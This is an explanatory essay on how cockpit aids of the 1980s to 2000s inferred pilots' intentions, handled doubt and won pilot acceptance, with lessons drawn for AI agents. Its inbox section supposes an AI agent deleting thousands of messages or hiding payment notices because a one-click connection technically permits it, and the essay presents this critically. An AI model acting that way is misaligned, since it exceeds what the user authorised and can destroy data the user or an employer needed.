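# Lessons from cockpit intent inference for AI assistants that act on inferred user goals

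## What cockpit intent inference is and how AI agents do something similar

Cockpit intent inference is the use of software to work out what a pilot is trying to do from the pilot's actions and the aircraft's situation. Between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, research programmes in the United States, Germany and Britain built cockpit aids that did this, most of them for military crews whose displays showed more information than a person could absorb in the time available. The aids used what they inferred to rearrange displays, propose plans or carry out tasks. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that handle email, files or code for a user, now do something similar. The user types a short instruction, and the agent has to fill in what the user left unsaid before acting.

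### Two minutes in a helicopter

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) explains one of these aids, the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, through a representative scenario of about two minutes rather than a record of an actual flight. Two pilots are flying an attack and scout helicopter towards an area they have orders to reconnoitre. Their maps cover a wide area and show routes and other navigation symbols. Then they meet an enemy threat that nobody had planned for.

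The aid adds "Actions on Contact", the drill for an unexpected meeting with the enemy, to its list of the crew's current tasks. Here the drill consists of a manoeuvre to make the helicopter harder to detect, a sensor scan to identify the threat, and a short "spot report". While that task is active, each crew member's three screens generally show a sensor page, a tactical map and a flight page. The map shows threat icons and the range of enemy weapons instead of navigation symbols, and zooms in on the ground around the threat.

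When the crew decides to fight, the aid infers that as well, adds an "Attack" task, and changes the displays without the pilots asking. It may replace the copilot's flight page with a weapons page. It also opens a window that explains a recommended firing position, with scores on nine criteria, and places the window where it hides as little of the threat picture as possible.

Only part of this example depends on inferring what the crew intends. If the helicopter's sensors detect the threat, that switches on Actions on Contact, and the software doesn't need to infer what the pilots want. But sensors can be wrong, and those of the 1990s could not detect some threats, such as small-arms fire. The software must then rely on the crew's behaviour. When the pilot starts evasive manoeuvres, swings the weapons round and gets on the radio, a component called the Crew Intent Estimator infers from this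 pattern that the crew is carrying out Actions on Contact, although no sensor has reported an enemy. The same component also infers the later "Attack" task. This is intent inference, which means working out a person's current goal or plan from their actions and situation, without being told it. The estimator does this by plan recognition, a family of methods that match observed actions to known plans.

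The aid matched what it observed against a task model, a stored description of the tasks a user may perform, how each starts and ends, and what it requires. Miller and Hannen's model, the Task Network, covered essentially every task the crew could perform in the aircraft and the alternative ways of performing it. Before take-off, someone prepared a version for the particular mission. In flight, a pilot's action or a change in the outside world could start a task or mark it complete, so the network held a running list of active, expected and finished tasks. Designers also recorded in advance what information each task called for and which displays could supply it, so a single new entry on the list could change three screens. The approach suited Army helicopter flying because doctrine covers most situations and crews train in it heavily.

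Miller and Hannen class the whole arrangement as an associate system, a cockpit aid that takes initiative across many tasks but generally follows the pilot's lead. They do not count the same helicopter's advanced sensors and targeting equipment as an associate, because each served one function without reference to the crew's goals. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) reports that designers preferred the word "associate" to "drone", "assistant" and "coach" because they wanted a machine with some authority to start actions of its own, and even to interrupt the pilot, in pursuit of goals it shared with the pilot.

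### From the goal to the action

The scenario treats inferring the goal, deciding what would help, and having permission to do it as a single step. They are worth separating because any one of them can go wrong on its own.

The goal inference was mostly invisible to the crew, but four small lit buttons on each pilot's instrument panel showed in text the current mission context and the top-priority task that the aid attributed to the pilot, the copilot and itself. A pilot could press the buttons to replace a wrong inference with the right task.

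After correctly inferring what the crew was doing, the aid still had to decide how to respond. If the crew was in Actions on Contact, for example, it had to choose which page to put on each screen and what to remove to make room. The Cockpit Information Manager, the part of the aid that ran the displays, compared possible arrangements by how well they met the crew's information needs, how much work they would leave the crew, and how far they departed from what pilots expected to see. It repeated the calculation whenever the list of active tasks changed, but the result only occasionally changed the screens. Even with the goal correctly inferred, a bad choice of arrangement could put an explanatory window on top of the threat it concerned.

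The spot report is the clearest example of permission. The pilots might authorise the aid to consider leaving the report to the copilot, handling it with the copilot's final approval, or handling it without approval. The aid could choose only among the divisions of labour they had approved beforehand, and they could mark one as strongly preferred. Two crews could therefore have the same goal and benefit equally from an automatic report, though only one had allowed it. Authority here means what a user lets an assistant do, as distinct from what the assistant can do or what it infers the user wants. Miller and Dorneich report that the general rule in the associate programmes was for the operator to authorise the aid's actions "whenever feasible", before the mission, during it, or immediately before the action.

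Much of this still existed only as a design when pilots first tried the aid in full-mission simulation in early 1998. Because time and money were short, the simulator left out the allocation of tasks between crew and automation, and it estimated intent only for Actions on Contact. The pilots' largely favourable ratings are therefore evidence about managed displays and one inferred task, and they give little evidence of how crews would have responded to an aid that sent reports for them.

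### The programmes, their cost and what flew

The Pilot's Associate, an American programme for single-seat fighters, was the first project to give the associate idea a large budget. It was one of three showcase applications in the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in 1983 to turn computing research into military systems. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), early studies led to a design with five cooperating expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. These were to handle mission planning, aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics, and communication with the pilot.

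Sources differ on when the programme began. Miller and Dorneich say 1985, but they also quote a 1991 article by Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, who ran the work for the Air Force, that gives February 1986. The later date fits better with Roland and Shiman's account, in which the Air Force was still preparing its description of the system during 1985 and 1986. The cost is less certain. Miller and Dorneich report two parallel awards of about $40 million each, to Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. The Good Science Project reports in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* that DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell, and that each company was willing to bear half the development costs. Even if the companies matched those awards, the total would be only $44 million. The larger figure may include later phases of work.

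Lockheed gave its first major demonstration in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised on evasive action and released flares, but it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. The expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, since each had its own objective. Lockheed's remedy was to infer the pilot's intent and make the advice fit it, so intent inference was partly a way to keep the advice consistent. Both contractors had shown a full simulated mission by 1991. By then, according to the Good Science Project, it was becoming clear that the system would not reach Air Force cockpits, partly because the software could not perform certain key tasks, such as recognising particular manoeuvres.

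The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate tested the idea in flight. Miller and Hannen describe a five-year, $80 million research contract, at the time the Army's largest research and development commitment. Miller and Dorneich date the programme to 1995–99, but the contract number in Miller and Hannen includes the digits 93, so the contract was probably awarded in fiscal year 1993. *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate completes first flight in Apache Longbow*, in Aviation Week, reports that the system first flew on 2 October 1998, for about two hours, in a modified AH-64D Apache Longbow. In October 1999 the prime contractor, Boeing (1999), announced that the aircraft had completed more than 91 sorties in two months of testing at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground. Miller and Dorneich describe a "twelve-month" series of flight tests, probably counting from the first flight. Boeing also stressed that the pilot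 could accept or reject any action the system suggested.

In Germany, Reiner Onken's group at the armed forces university in Munich developed two related systems, CASSY and CAMA. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports that CASSY had been tested successfully on ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German aerospace centre DLR. CAMA, short for Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, was for military transport crews. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) reports that ten German Air Force transport pilots flew with CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998, and that it flew in ATTAS in March 2000. CAMA compared the pilot's actions with those it expected and classified any departure as an error or intentional. For an error, it warned the pilot and proposed a correction. If the departure looked intentional, CAMA revised its own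 plan to fit, without the pilot having to explain anything.

The British Cognitive Cockpit was a three-year Ministry of Defence project for fast-jet pilots that ended with a demonstration at Farnborough on 23 March 2001. Aviation Today (2005) places its origins in the late 1990s and describes a simulator based on the F-16. The system estimated the pilot's workload from brain activity, other bodily signals and use of the controls. Its designers went further on the permission step than the Americans had. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) sets out six levels of automation, from full pilot command to fully automatic. Pilots assigned tasks to these levels in what the designers called contracts, and the software could change a task's level by itself only under rules the pilot had agreed to.

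Miller and Dorneich conservatively estimate that more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries have spent a total of $240 million on associate systems. By their figures, the two American programmes account for about two thirds of that. Miller and Dorneich don't give separate costs for the German and British work.

There is little evidence of operational use. Boeing (1999) presented the helicopter to the press in July 1999 and described the technology as still in development and in need of further tests before fielding. Miller and Dorneich wrote in 2006 that the F-22 fighter was incorporating associate technologies, but they cite a contractor's web page for this and do not specify the functions. The programmes mainly produced simulator studies and test flights with professional pilots, and cockpit assistants remain a research subject. In autumn 2025, DLR (2025) was studying a new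 one, AIR-DA, with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator.

### An agent and an untidy inbox

Miller and Dorneich describe Microsoft's Office Assistants, including the animated paperclip Clippy, as the largest and most fully deployed associate system up to 2006. Microsoft's researchers had little or no contact with the aviation work, but they pursued similar goals by similar methods. Clippy is remembered for offering help with tasks, whereas present-day AI agents can carry them out.

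An agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own, so the developer gives it a list of tools for tasks such as searching, moving and deleting messages. Each tool has a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model produces a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out the request on the mailbox and returns the result to the model. The model may then produce another tool call, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final reply to the user.

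Suppose a user with 6,000 messages types "tidy my inbox" and goes to lunch. The agent runs a few searches and finds newsletters, receipts, old conversations with colleagues, and forty unanswered messages from clients. Unlike the helicopter crew, this user has given an instruction, but it fits several goals. The user may want to make the client messages stand out, free some storage, or sort everything into folders by project. The agent has to infer which from the wording, the existing folders, and any evidence of how the user has treated similar mail. It usually has nothing like the Task Network and relies on what the model learned in training.

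Suppose the agent correctly infers that the user wants to see the client messages. It could label them, archive the newsletters, or create a rule that moves all automated mail out of sight. The rule looks the most thorough, but it would also hide the payment notices that some clients' accounting systems send. The agent would then be helping poorly with a goal it had inferred correctly, as in the cockpit example where a window covers the threat symbol.

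Deleting the 4,000 oldest messages would also clear the view, and the agent may well be able to do it, because people often connect a mail account with a single click that gives access to every function. That click shows what the software can do, but it is weak evidence that the user agreed to a mass deletion, just as a working radio would not have shown that a crew wanted its spot reports sent without the copilot's approval. If the mailbox belongs to an employer with a legal duty to keep its correspondence, the agent could be right about what the user wants and still need someone else's permission to delete the messages.

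## How cockpit aids inferred a pilot's goal and handled doubt

Cockpit aids had only control movements, switch positions and sensor readings to work from, without even the three words that the user typed to the inbox agent. They inferred a plan that would explain the pilot's action, and then the goal that the plan served. The Pilot's Associate did this by searching a graph. Rouse and Hammer, in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, illustrate the search with a simple example, the landing gear.

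### From a lever to a goal

Actions sit at the bottom of the graph, with plans and goals above them. Links run up from each item to every plan or goal that might explain it, and each link has a rule for when that explanation holds. Raising the landing gear has four such links. The pilot may be climbing away after take-off, or going around, which means abandoning a landing and circling to try again. The pilot may also be raising the wheels to lower them again because they failed to lock, or may have given up on the wheels and be preparing to land on the aircraft's belly.

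When the lever moves, the software tests the four rules against the state of the aircraft. The rule for a belly landing holds only if, after several attempts, no more than one of the three sets of wheels works. If the aircraft is low over the runway with its wheels locked and its engines at high power, only the go-around rule holds. If a go-around is already among the active plans, the software stops searching. Otherwise it moves up from the go-around to a goal above it, then to a plan above that goal, and so on until it reaches something that is already active.

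Exclusion links join incompatible plans, so the go-around then switches off the normal landing. Information links connect each plan to what the pilot needs to see while carrying it out. A normal landing, for example, may call for a map of the airport and its radio frequencies.

The rules have to describe what the pilot is doing, which designers can easily confuse with what the pilot ought to be doing. Rouse and Hammer give the example of a landing at low thrust, where they say the rule should check how much thrust the pilot is using. Because the aid already monitors the engines, a designer might instead write a rule that looks for engine faults, but that rule would miss a pilot with healthy engines who is practicing a low-thrust approach.

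Sometimes two plans fit the pilot's actions, and the aircraft's state doesn't show which one the pilot is following. A pilot who lowers the wheels a second time may be landing normally or may still be dealing with a wheel that won't lock, and the software can't tell which until some seconds later. In one case, Rouse and Hammer suggest deleting a link in the graph so that the software always treats lowering the gear as part of a landing. An ordinary climb and a noise-reducing climb also look identical when the gear comes up. For these, they suggest a single plan with a parameter for whether the pilot is following the noise procedure. Both fixes remove the ambiguity when the graph is designed, so the software doesn't have to represent it in flight.

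Working out when a plan has ended is harder. The exclusion links clear an old plan only when a competing plan replaces it, but a pilot can abandon a plan just by no longer acting on it. Rouse and Hammer concluded that the software needed another mechanism to handle such cases.

### Two readings of a hard turn

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had more information to work with, because its Task Network already held the mission plan. Much of the Crew Intent Estimator's work was checking whether the crew was still following that plan. According to Miller and Hannen, it compared the pilots' actions and outside events with the plans in the network, using stored knowledge of goals and side effects. If the crew seemed to be trying to do something else, the estimator could revise the network to show a different set of tasks. It recognised plans using templates, which are stored patterns of behaviour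 typical of a task.

Suppose a crew is approaching a target it has orders to attack. The pilot drops behind a ridge and turns hard, the weapons swing round, and the copilot gets on the radio. These actions fit the template for Actions on Contact, but they also fit the opening of a deliberate attack, in which a crew hides its approach, moves to a firing position and readies its weapons.

The network helps a little, since it predicted an attack as the next task. The absence of any sensor report of a surprise threat also helps, but not much, since sensors miss some threats. If the software selects Actions on Contact, the copilot will probably keep a flight page on one screen when the attack requires a weapons page.

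Crews in the 1998 simulations ran into this confusion. Miller and Hannen list it among the things to improve before the flight tests, and pilots' ratings also suggested some false alarms. Miller and Hannen proposed either better "inhibits", meaning conditions that stop the Actions on Contact displays from appearing during a deliberate attack, or better discrimination between the two intentions. The simulator's estimator covered only Actions on Contact, so it had no attack template to compare with the one it was matching. An inhibit would have resolved the confusion by rule, much as deleting a link did in the Pilot's Associate.

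### Actions that fit no plan

Suppose a fighter pilot lowers the gear far from any runway, and no rule in the graph accounts for it. The pilot may have made an error, but Rouse and Hammer also list other explanations. The hydraulic system may be starting to fail, and the pilot has formed a new intention to lower the wheels while there is still enough pressure. Or the pilot may be making a normal landing on a stretch of highway that the aid has no record of, in which case the fault is a gap in the task model. A warning would suit the error and a revised plan would suit the failing hydraulics, but nobody can fill a gap in the model during the flight.

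When the Pilot's Associate couldn't explain a pilot's action, it sent the action to an error monitor, which assessed how serious it was. An intentional action that the designers hadn't foreseen was therefore handled as a possible mistake. Rouse and Hammer saw this danger in one of their examples, in which a pilot lands with a gear light that shows the wheels unlocked. The fault may be in the sensor, so any message should avoid implying that the pilot has done something wrong.

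In a direct search for gaps, a retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 hours in military aircraft watched a demonstration of the Pilot's Associate and pointed out where the displays were wrong. The demonstration was recorded because a live run would have been several times slower than real time. He found 22 problems in the 37-minute mission. Only one was a wrongly set number, while many came from missing models or inputs. For example, the software could not represent that a pilot would want to know the positions of certain friendly aircraft. One pilot and one scenario are not enough to estimate an error rate, and the complaints were about displays and only indirectly about goals. Still, the main problem was gaps in what the designers had modelled, which an error monitor is poorly suited to recognise.

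Miller and Hannen do not describe what the helicopter's estimator did with behaviour that matched no template. The Task Network was so comprehensive that the designers may have expected such behaviour to be rare. The crew could also correct the task with the panel buttons.

### Intention or error in CASSY and CAMA

The Munich group worked on this problem directly. Wittig and Onken (1993), in *Inferring Pilot Intent and Error as a Basis for Electronic Crew Assistance*, had already addressed pilot intent and error together at the time of CASSY. The group's early method was heuristic classification, which uses rules of thumb to sort a case into one of several predefined categories.

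An assistant needs a model of what the pilot should be doing before it can notice a departure. Lenz and Onken explain that CAMA had two such models. A normative model described flying as handbooks and air traffic regulations prescribe it, and an adaptive model described the individual pilot's habits. Without the adaptive model, a pilot who always slows down a little early would keep appearing to depart from the plan. CAMA judged departures with fuzzy rules, so a condition such as "well left of track" could be true to a degree.

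CAMA then compared the departure with the mission's objectives and the flight plan's goals. The pilot could enter some of these directly, and CAMA inferred others from the pilot's actions. Suppose a transport aircraft turns 20 degrees left of its planned track. If CAMA's weather data show a storm ahead, the turn makes sense as a way around it, and CAMA adapts its internal plan. If the data show no storm, hostile radar or other traffic, CAMA has no goal that the turn would serve, so it treats the turn as an error, warns the pilot and proposes a way back.

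But the pilot may have seen smoke from a gun position that no sensor has reported. CAMA would still classify the turn as an error, because its two categories don't allow for facts it lacks. Lenz and Onken do note that a crew may depart from CAMA's proposals because of factors nobody considered when designing the system. CAMA then treats the crew's response as new evidence and assesses the situation again, as it would if this pilot ignored the warning and held the new heading.

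If CAMA mistook an intention for an error, the pilot would get an unnecessary warning and could ignore it. But if it mistook an error for an intention, it would adapt its plan to the error without warning the pilot. For example, if the pilot had drifted off course, CAMA would plan from the wrong course. It would still warn of a possible collision, because it also monitored the terrain and other aircraft and gave those warnings regardless of the pilot's intent.

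How often CAMA made either mistake is unknown, because Lenz and Onken report pilots' ratings of the system but not how many departures it classified correctly.

Strenzke (2011) explains why the classification is difficult. A person's goals lead to a plan, the plan to actions, and the actions to visible behaviour. Along the way, the person may choose a bad plan, forget a step, or press the wrong switch. A machine can observe only the resulting behaviour. A left turn could come from a sound plan to go left, a bad plan to go left, or a plan to go right that the pilot carried out incorrectly.

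### Ways of representing doubt

The aids described so far mostly held one interpretation of what the pilot was doing and revised it later if necessary. They could track several active tasks at once, but not competing explanations of the same action.

An alternative is to keep several interpretations open until the evidence distinguishes between them. Callantine's *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data* describes the Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS), which works roughly this way. CATS predicts what the crew should do next and leaves any action that doesn't match uninterpreted until more data arrive. Callantine ran it on data recorded aboard a NASA Boeing 757.

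In Callantine's example, the crew was level at 12,000 feet and had just been cleared to climb to 16,000. CATS predicted that a pilot would dial in the new altitude. Instead, a pilot pressed the switch for VNAV, a mode in which the autopilot follows a programmed vertical path. CATS did not mark this as an error immediately. VNAV will not engage until someone sets a new altitude, so the aircraft was still level a little later, and CATS then marked the press as an error. Somebody pressed VNAV again before a pilot had finished dialling in the altitude, and CATS eventually marked that as an error too.

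A pilot then twice pressed the switch for a different climb mode. VNAV was the preferred mode in CATS's model, but the other mode engaged, so CATS classified both presses as a correct alternative. Because it had waited, CATS could distinguish a mistake from an acceptable choice that it hadn't predicted. Callantine adds that the errors did not affect safety, and that it would be unreasonable to hold crews on a test flight to strict procedures. An "error" here was therefore a departure from a model that these pilots had no duty to follow.

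Hidden Markov models assign a probability to each alternative. Such a model represents a person as always being in one of a fixed set of states that nobody can observe directly, each of which makes certain observable actions more or less likely. It also includes the probability of moving from each state to each other state. After every observation, the software updates the probability of each state.

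The hard turn in the helicopter illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that just before the turn, after allowing for a possible change of task, the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to Actions on Contact and 0.6 to a deliberate attack, and that the chance of seeing such a turn is 0.6 during contact and 0.2 during an attack. Multiplying gives 0.24 for contact and 0.12 for attack, or two thirds and one third when rescaled to add up to one. Contact is now the better explanation, but attack remains a serious possibility.

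The European project A-PiMod (Applying Pilot Models for Safer Aircraft) used a model of this kind for airliners in the mid-2010s. Its hidden states were eight flight tasks, such as setting the flaps or changing altitude, and its observations were the buttons, knobs and levers the pilots used. Six professional crews flew scenarios of about 15 minutes in a DLR simulator, and an expert labelled the recordings with the task in progress. The researchers estimated the model's probabilities by counting how often each task followed another and how often each action occurred during each task. They then adjusted the counts so that sequences missing from the recordings did not get a probability of zero.

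On two scenarios kept back for testing, the most probable task differed from the expert's label in only 0.69% of cases. For most of the recording the task was "monitor", which meant that none of the other seven was under way. Without those stretches, the error rate was 0.39%. These are the clearest accuracy figures for any of the aids here, but the problem was easy. A pilot who turns the altitude knob is very probably changing the altitude, and the researchers attributed the result to how closely actions matched tasks in their data. The model did not infer why the pilot wanted a different altitude. It also had no state for an unknown intention, so even an unfamiliar action had to count towards one of the eight tasks.

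Dempster-Shafer theory can give weight to a single explanation or to a group of them. Weight on a group means that one of the explanations is right, but the evidence doesn't show which. Suppose the hard turn puts a weight of 0.5 on contact and leaves 0.5 on "contact or attack". The copilot then checks the weapons settings, which put 0.4 on attack and leave 0.6 undecided.

To combine the two pieces of evidence, the software multiplies each weight from one by each weight from the other. One product, 0.2, falls on the contradiction that the task is only contact and also only attack. The standard rule discards this product and rescales the rest, leaving 0.375 on contact, 0.25 on attack and 0.375 undecided. An ordinary probability model would have to divide the undecided part between the two tasks. The discarded part may also matter, because strong conflict can be a sign that the real plan isn't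 on the list.

FRICO, a recent assistant from the same Munich university as CAMA, uses this theory for the lowest step only. Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam (*FRICO*, 2023) designed it for people who fly light aircraft alone. It combines where the pilot is looking with how the pilot uses the controls and screens to infer which action is under way. A planning program then returns a single plan, the shortest one that best accounts for the detected actions. Jamakatel and colleagues report no accuracy figures for either step.

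### Whether doubt changed what the aids did

An aid that estimates a two-thirds chance of contact could make a smaller change to the screens than one that treats contact as certain, or it could wait or ask the pilot. In the published designs, however, the software had usually selected one interpretation before choosing an action.

The Pilot's Associate chose its plan-based displays to meet the information needs of the active plans. The software inferred some of these plans, but others needed no inference because a planning component had proposed them and the pilot had accepted. The displays used both kinds in the same way, and Rouse and Hammer do not describe any grading of plans by how well the evidence supported them.

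In the helicopter, the Cockpit Information Manager received a list of active tasks in order of priority. Miller and Hannen describe what it weighed when arranging the screens, but they don't mention the chance that the crew wasn't doing a listed task at all. Because the manager favored stable screens, it would have held back some changes based on weak inferences, but also some well-founded ones. In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller later described themselves as "consumers" of the conclusions of intent inference, which fits this division between inferring tasks and arranging screens.

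CAMA's response depended on its classification. When it inferred that the pilot had made an error, it made a proposal that the pilot could refuse. But Lenz and Onken describe no separate response for cases where error and intention seemed about equally likely. FRICO's planner receives a list of actions and returns one plan, so doubt about the pilot's intention has no obvious way to influence the guidance.

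CATS is the clearest exception, because it postponed its conclusion when the evidence was uncertain. The delay was acceptable in Callantine's test because CATS was analysing a recorded flight, not assisting a crew. A helicopter crew under fire may need the right map within seconds.

In A-PiMod's design, doubt about the pilots' goal could have had more effect on the system's decisions. The intention model was meant to pass its probabilities to other components, which estimated the risk in the cockpit and could shift tasks between the pilots and the automation. But the published test covered the intention model alone and scored only its most probable task.

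More recently, Künzel and Schulte (2023), in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, proposed inferring a helicopter pilot's plan with partially observable Markov decision processes. In these models, software that cannot observe the true state keeps a probability for each possible state and chooses actions by their expected results across all of them. They wanted a system that could still help when events had made the original plan obsolete, and said they chose this method because the mission's course and surroundings were uncertain. They had not yet developed the assistant's functions or tested them with pilots in a simulator.

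## Why pilots accepted an aid that sometimes misread them

The crews who flew with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in 1998 noticed that it sometimes mistook their intentions, yet they rated it well and left it switched on. Two of its developers later attributed this partly to a small display that let pilots see and correct what the aid had inferred. Pilots may also have accepted the aid because it behaved predictably and its mistakes had minor consequences. If the display explains their acceptance, AI agents should show users how they have interpreted a request. If minor consequences were enough, showing users a plan may help less than it seems to.

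### The 1998 simulation

Boeing ran the trial in February and March 1998 in its full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona. Four crews of two pilots took part, and each crew trained and flew together as it would in the field. Over two weeks, the pilots averaged 13.9 hours in the classroom and 10.8 in the simulator. People played the operations centre, the friendly artillery and up to three accompanying aircraft. A crew's orders could change mid-mission.

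Every crew flew two versions of the helicopter. Both had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, but only one had the associate, which merged sensor data, assessed the situation, proposed plans and managed the displays. Each crew flew 14 part-missions of 20 to 50 minutes, seven with each version. These focused on particular functions, so their storylines could be fragmentary. Each crew also flew four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two with each version, in which it chose its own tactics. The testers varied which version came first.

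Giving both versions the new equipment was sensible, because better sensors could otherwise have explained any benefit. But the comparison tested the associate as a whole. A crew might have valued the route planner and cared little about the managed screens, and Miller and Hannen acknowledge that neither the pilots nor the experimenters could easily separate the two.

After the last full mission with each version, the pilots answered a questionnaire by marking points on a scale from 1 to 5. These were their ratings of the intent estimator and of the display that showed its conclusions:

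| What the pilots rated | Average | Meaning on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| How often the aid switched to Actions on Contact when it should have | 4.15 | Slightly above "frequently" |
| How often it did so when the pilot meant to continue past the threat | 2.40 | Between "seldom" and "now and then" |
| Usefulness of seeing the inferred mission context | 4.4 | Above "of considerable use" |
| Usefulness of seeing the pilot's inferred task | 4.3 | Above "of considerable use" |
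| Usefulness of seeing the copilot's inferred task | 4.3 | Above "of considerable use" |
| Usefulness of seeing the aid's own task | 4.0 | "Of considerable use" |

The first two figures are the pilots' impressions of how often something happened, so 4.15 doesn't mean the aid recognised 83% of contacts. And the pilots could only report the false alarms they noticed.

The pilots rated four display behaviours separately: choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing windows, and moving and zooming the map. Before the trial, the team had decided that an average rating of 3.5 would be satisfactory, and three of the four behaviours reached it. On average, pilots said they overrode or corrected these behaviours between "seldom" and "now and then", and least often for symbols. They said the display manager as a whole "frequently" gave the right information at the right time and was almost always predictable.

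With the associate, pilots' workload fell from 57 to 46 on the Task Load Index, a questionnaire that scores demands such as time pressure and effort out of 100. The difference was statistically significant even with only eight pilots. Time pressure fell from 62 to 46 and effort from 63 to 49. Frustration, where irritation at wrong guesses might have shown up, fell from 53 to 46, although that change narrowly missed significance. Pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective on the five-point scale.

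The pilots could use a settings page to turn off any display behaviour before or during a mission. All eight left every one on throughout their full missions, which Miller and Hannen took as a sign of trust. This is limited evidence of trust, because a pilot who was merely content with the displays, or too busy to open a settings page, would also have left them on. Funk and Miller cite research by Reinhard Oppermann which found that people use only a small fraction of the adjustments a system offers, because adjusting takes work. Still, the result makes it unlikely that any pilot found a display behaviour intolerable.

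The simulator inferred intent for only one task and did not reassign tasks to automation, so a wrong inference could put the wrong page on a screen but couldn't send a report or take a task away from the copilot. Crews always had the display of inferred tasks when they flew with the associate, so the trial can't show how they would have rated the aid without that display.

Miller and Hannen were still analysing the objective performance data when they published these ratings. Benes and Robertson presented the simulation results to the American Helicopter Society in May 1999 in *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, and Robertson covered the flight programme a year later in *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*. The later debate about acceptance has still relied on what pilots said in 1998. In 2001, Funk and Miller cited the workload scores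 and the ratings in their argument. Miller and Dorneich count more than 90 flight tests but give no pilot ratings or performance figures from them. The first flight was an engineering test. FlightGlobal reported that it checked how the special cockpit worked with the aircraft in forward, sideways and backward flight at up to 155 knots.

### Four buttons that showed the inferred tasks

The display was a set of four lit buttons on which pilots could read and replace the tasks the aid had inferred. Suppose the aid mistakes the hard turn in a deliberate attack for "Actions on Contact". The new task appears on the pilot's button. The pilot presses it and puts "Attack" back, and the software rearranges the screens for the corrected task. Without the button, the pilot would have to call back the weapons page, restore the map symbols and reset the zoom separately. The aid would still have the wrong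 task on its list, so its next rearrangement could undo those repairs.

In earlier associate systems, pilots generally set limits before the mission by authorising certain behaviours. Miller and Dorneich describe the buttons as a way for a pilot in flight to tell the aid, in effect, to stop helping with an attack the pilot did not intend to make.

Some pilots may have rated the buttons highly without ever using them to check the aid's inferences. The display, whose full name was "Crew Coordination and Task Awareness", also told each pilot what the other was probably doing, and they may have valued that instead. Some pilots complained that they had too little training with the buttons, and Miller and Hannen don't report how often anyone pressed one.

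### The case that perfect inference might not be enough

Funk and Miller wrote their 2001 paper after working on both American associate programmes. Its subtitle states the thesis: even perfect inference of intent might not be good enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in dangerous jobs judge an aid by whether it does what they expect, as well as by whether it is technically right.
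2. If an aid infers a goal and acts on it silently, its user often can't tell whether the action fits what the user wants now.
3. Past accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the user's goal may have just changed.
4. Users would trust the aid more if they could state their intent, correct the aid's behaviour, and see it accept the correction.
5. So an aid that was always right could still fail to win trust if it acted silently, and designers should not let inference alone decide how a system adapts.

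They illustrate the second and third steps with a car's navigation system. Suppose you have just agreed with someone that you need milk, so you now plan to stop at a local shop. The system tells you to turn right, which may lead to the shop or may be part of the old route home. If the display hasn't changed, you have little reason to trust that the directions match your new plan, even if they do.

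Funk and Miller also cite research on human flight crews, which found that a "strong but silent" partner, a capable colleague who says little, can cause problems. They think an aid driven only by plan recognition puts software in that position. The comparison is suggestive, but the harm may not fully carry over, because a silent copilot also withholds warnings and doubts that a display manager may not have.

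The argument about a "perfect" aid works because users never know that the aid is always right. If a pilot did know this, the uncertainty in the second step would disappear, and so would most of the reason to check. The argument concerns the evidence a user has when the aid acts, and better inference alone doesn't supply that evidence.

The fourth step is a claim about how people behave, and it has less support. Funk and Miller ask readers whether they would trust a silent agent in a fighter cockpit, and they point to the helicopter trial, where acceptance was high and the task display averaged 4.25. The trial supports only their cautious claim that the display "may have influenced" the results.

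They also write that trying to make an aid too autonomous is a critical mistake, and that they made it "to some extent" in the Pilot's Associate, the fighter programme of the late 1980s. This is the judgement of people who worked on the system, and no experiment compared the Pilot's Associate with a version that showed its inferences. Miller and Dorneich, who present their own lessons as opinion, add that pilots were often unwilling to use associates in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them. That is good evidence that pilots wanted an override, but it is less clear whether they also needed to see the inferred task.

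### Whether predictability and cheap mistakes were enough

Miller and Hannen suggested in 1999 that the aid's predictability and the task display may have helped pilots tolerate its mistakes. It could also have helped that a false alarm in the simulator changed only the screens, so a pilot could correct it and carry on. Correcting it takes seconds that a crew under fire may not have, but that is far less serious than an action the crew can't reverse.

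The ratings fit this explanation as well as they fit Funk and Miller's. The two also overlap, since a pilot who sees "Actions on Contact" appear on a button can expect the map to change next, so the buttons may have been one reason the displays seemed predictable. A trial to separate the explanations would need some crews to fly without the buttons. Those crews should trust the aid less if Funk and Miller are right, even on missions where it made no mistakes, but should rate it about the same if predictable displays and mistakes that had minor consequences were enough for pilots to accept it.

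Nobody appears to have run that trial, but two later studies of pilots bear on it.

Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, tested a software associate for helicopter crews who also direct several drones. It compares what the crew is doing with the tasks the mission plan requires. If the crew neglects a task, the associate first points it out, and if the crew is overloaded, it simplifies the work. It takes over a task only when the danger is high and the crew can't cope. In the simulator, it sometimes took the consequential step of lowering the landing gear at the last moment.

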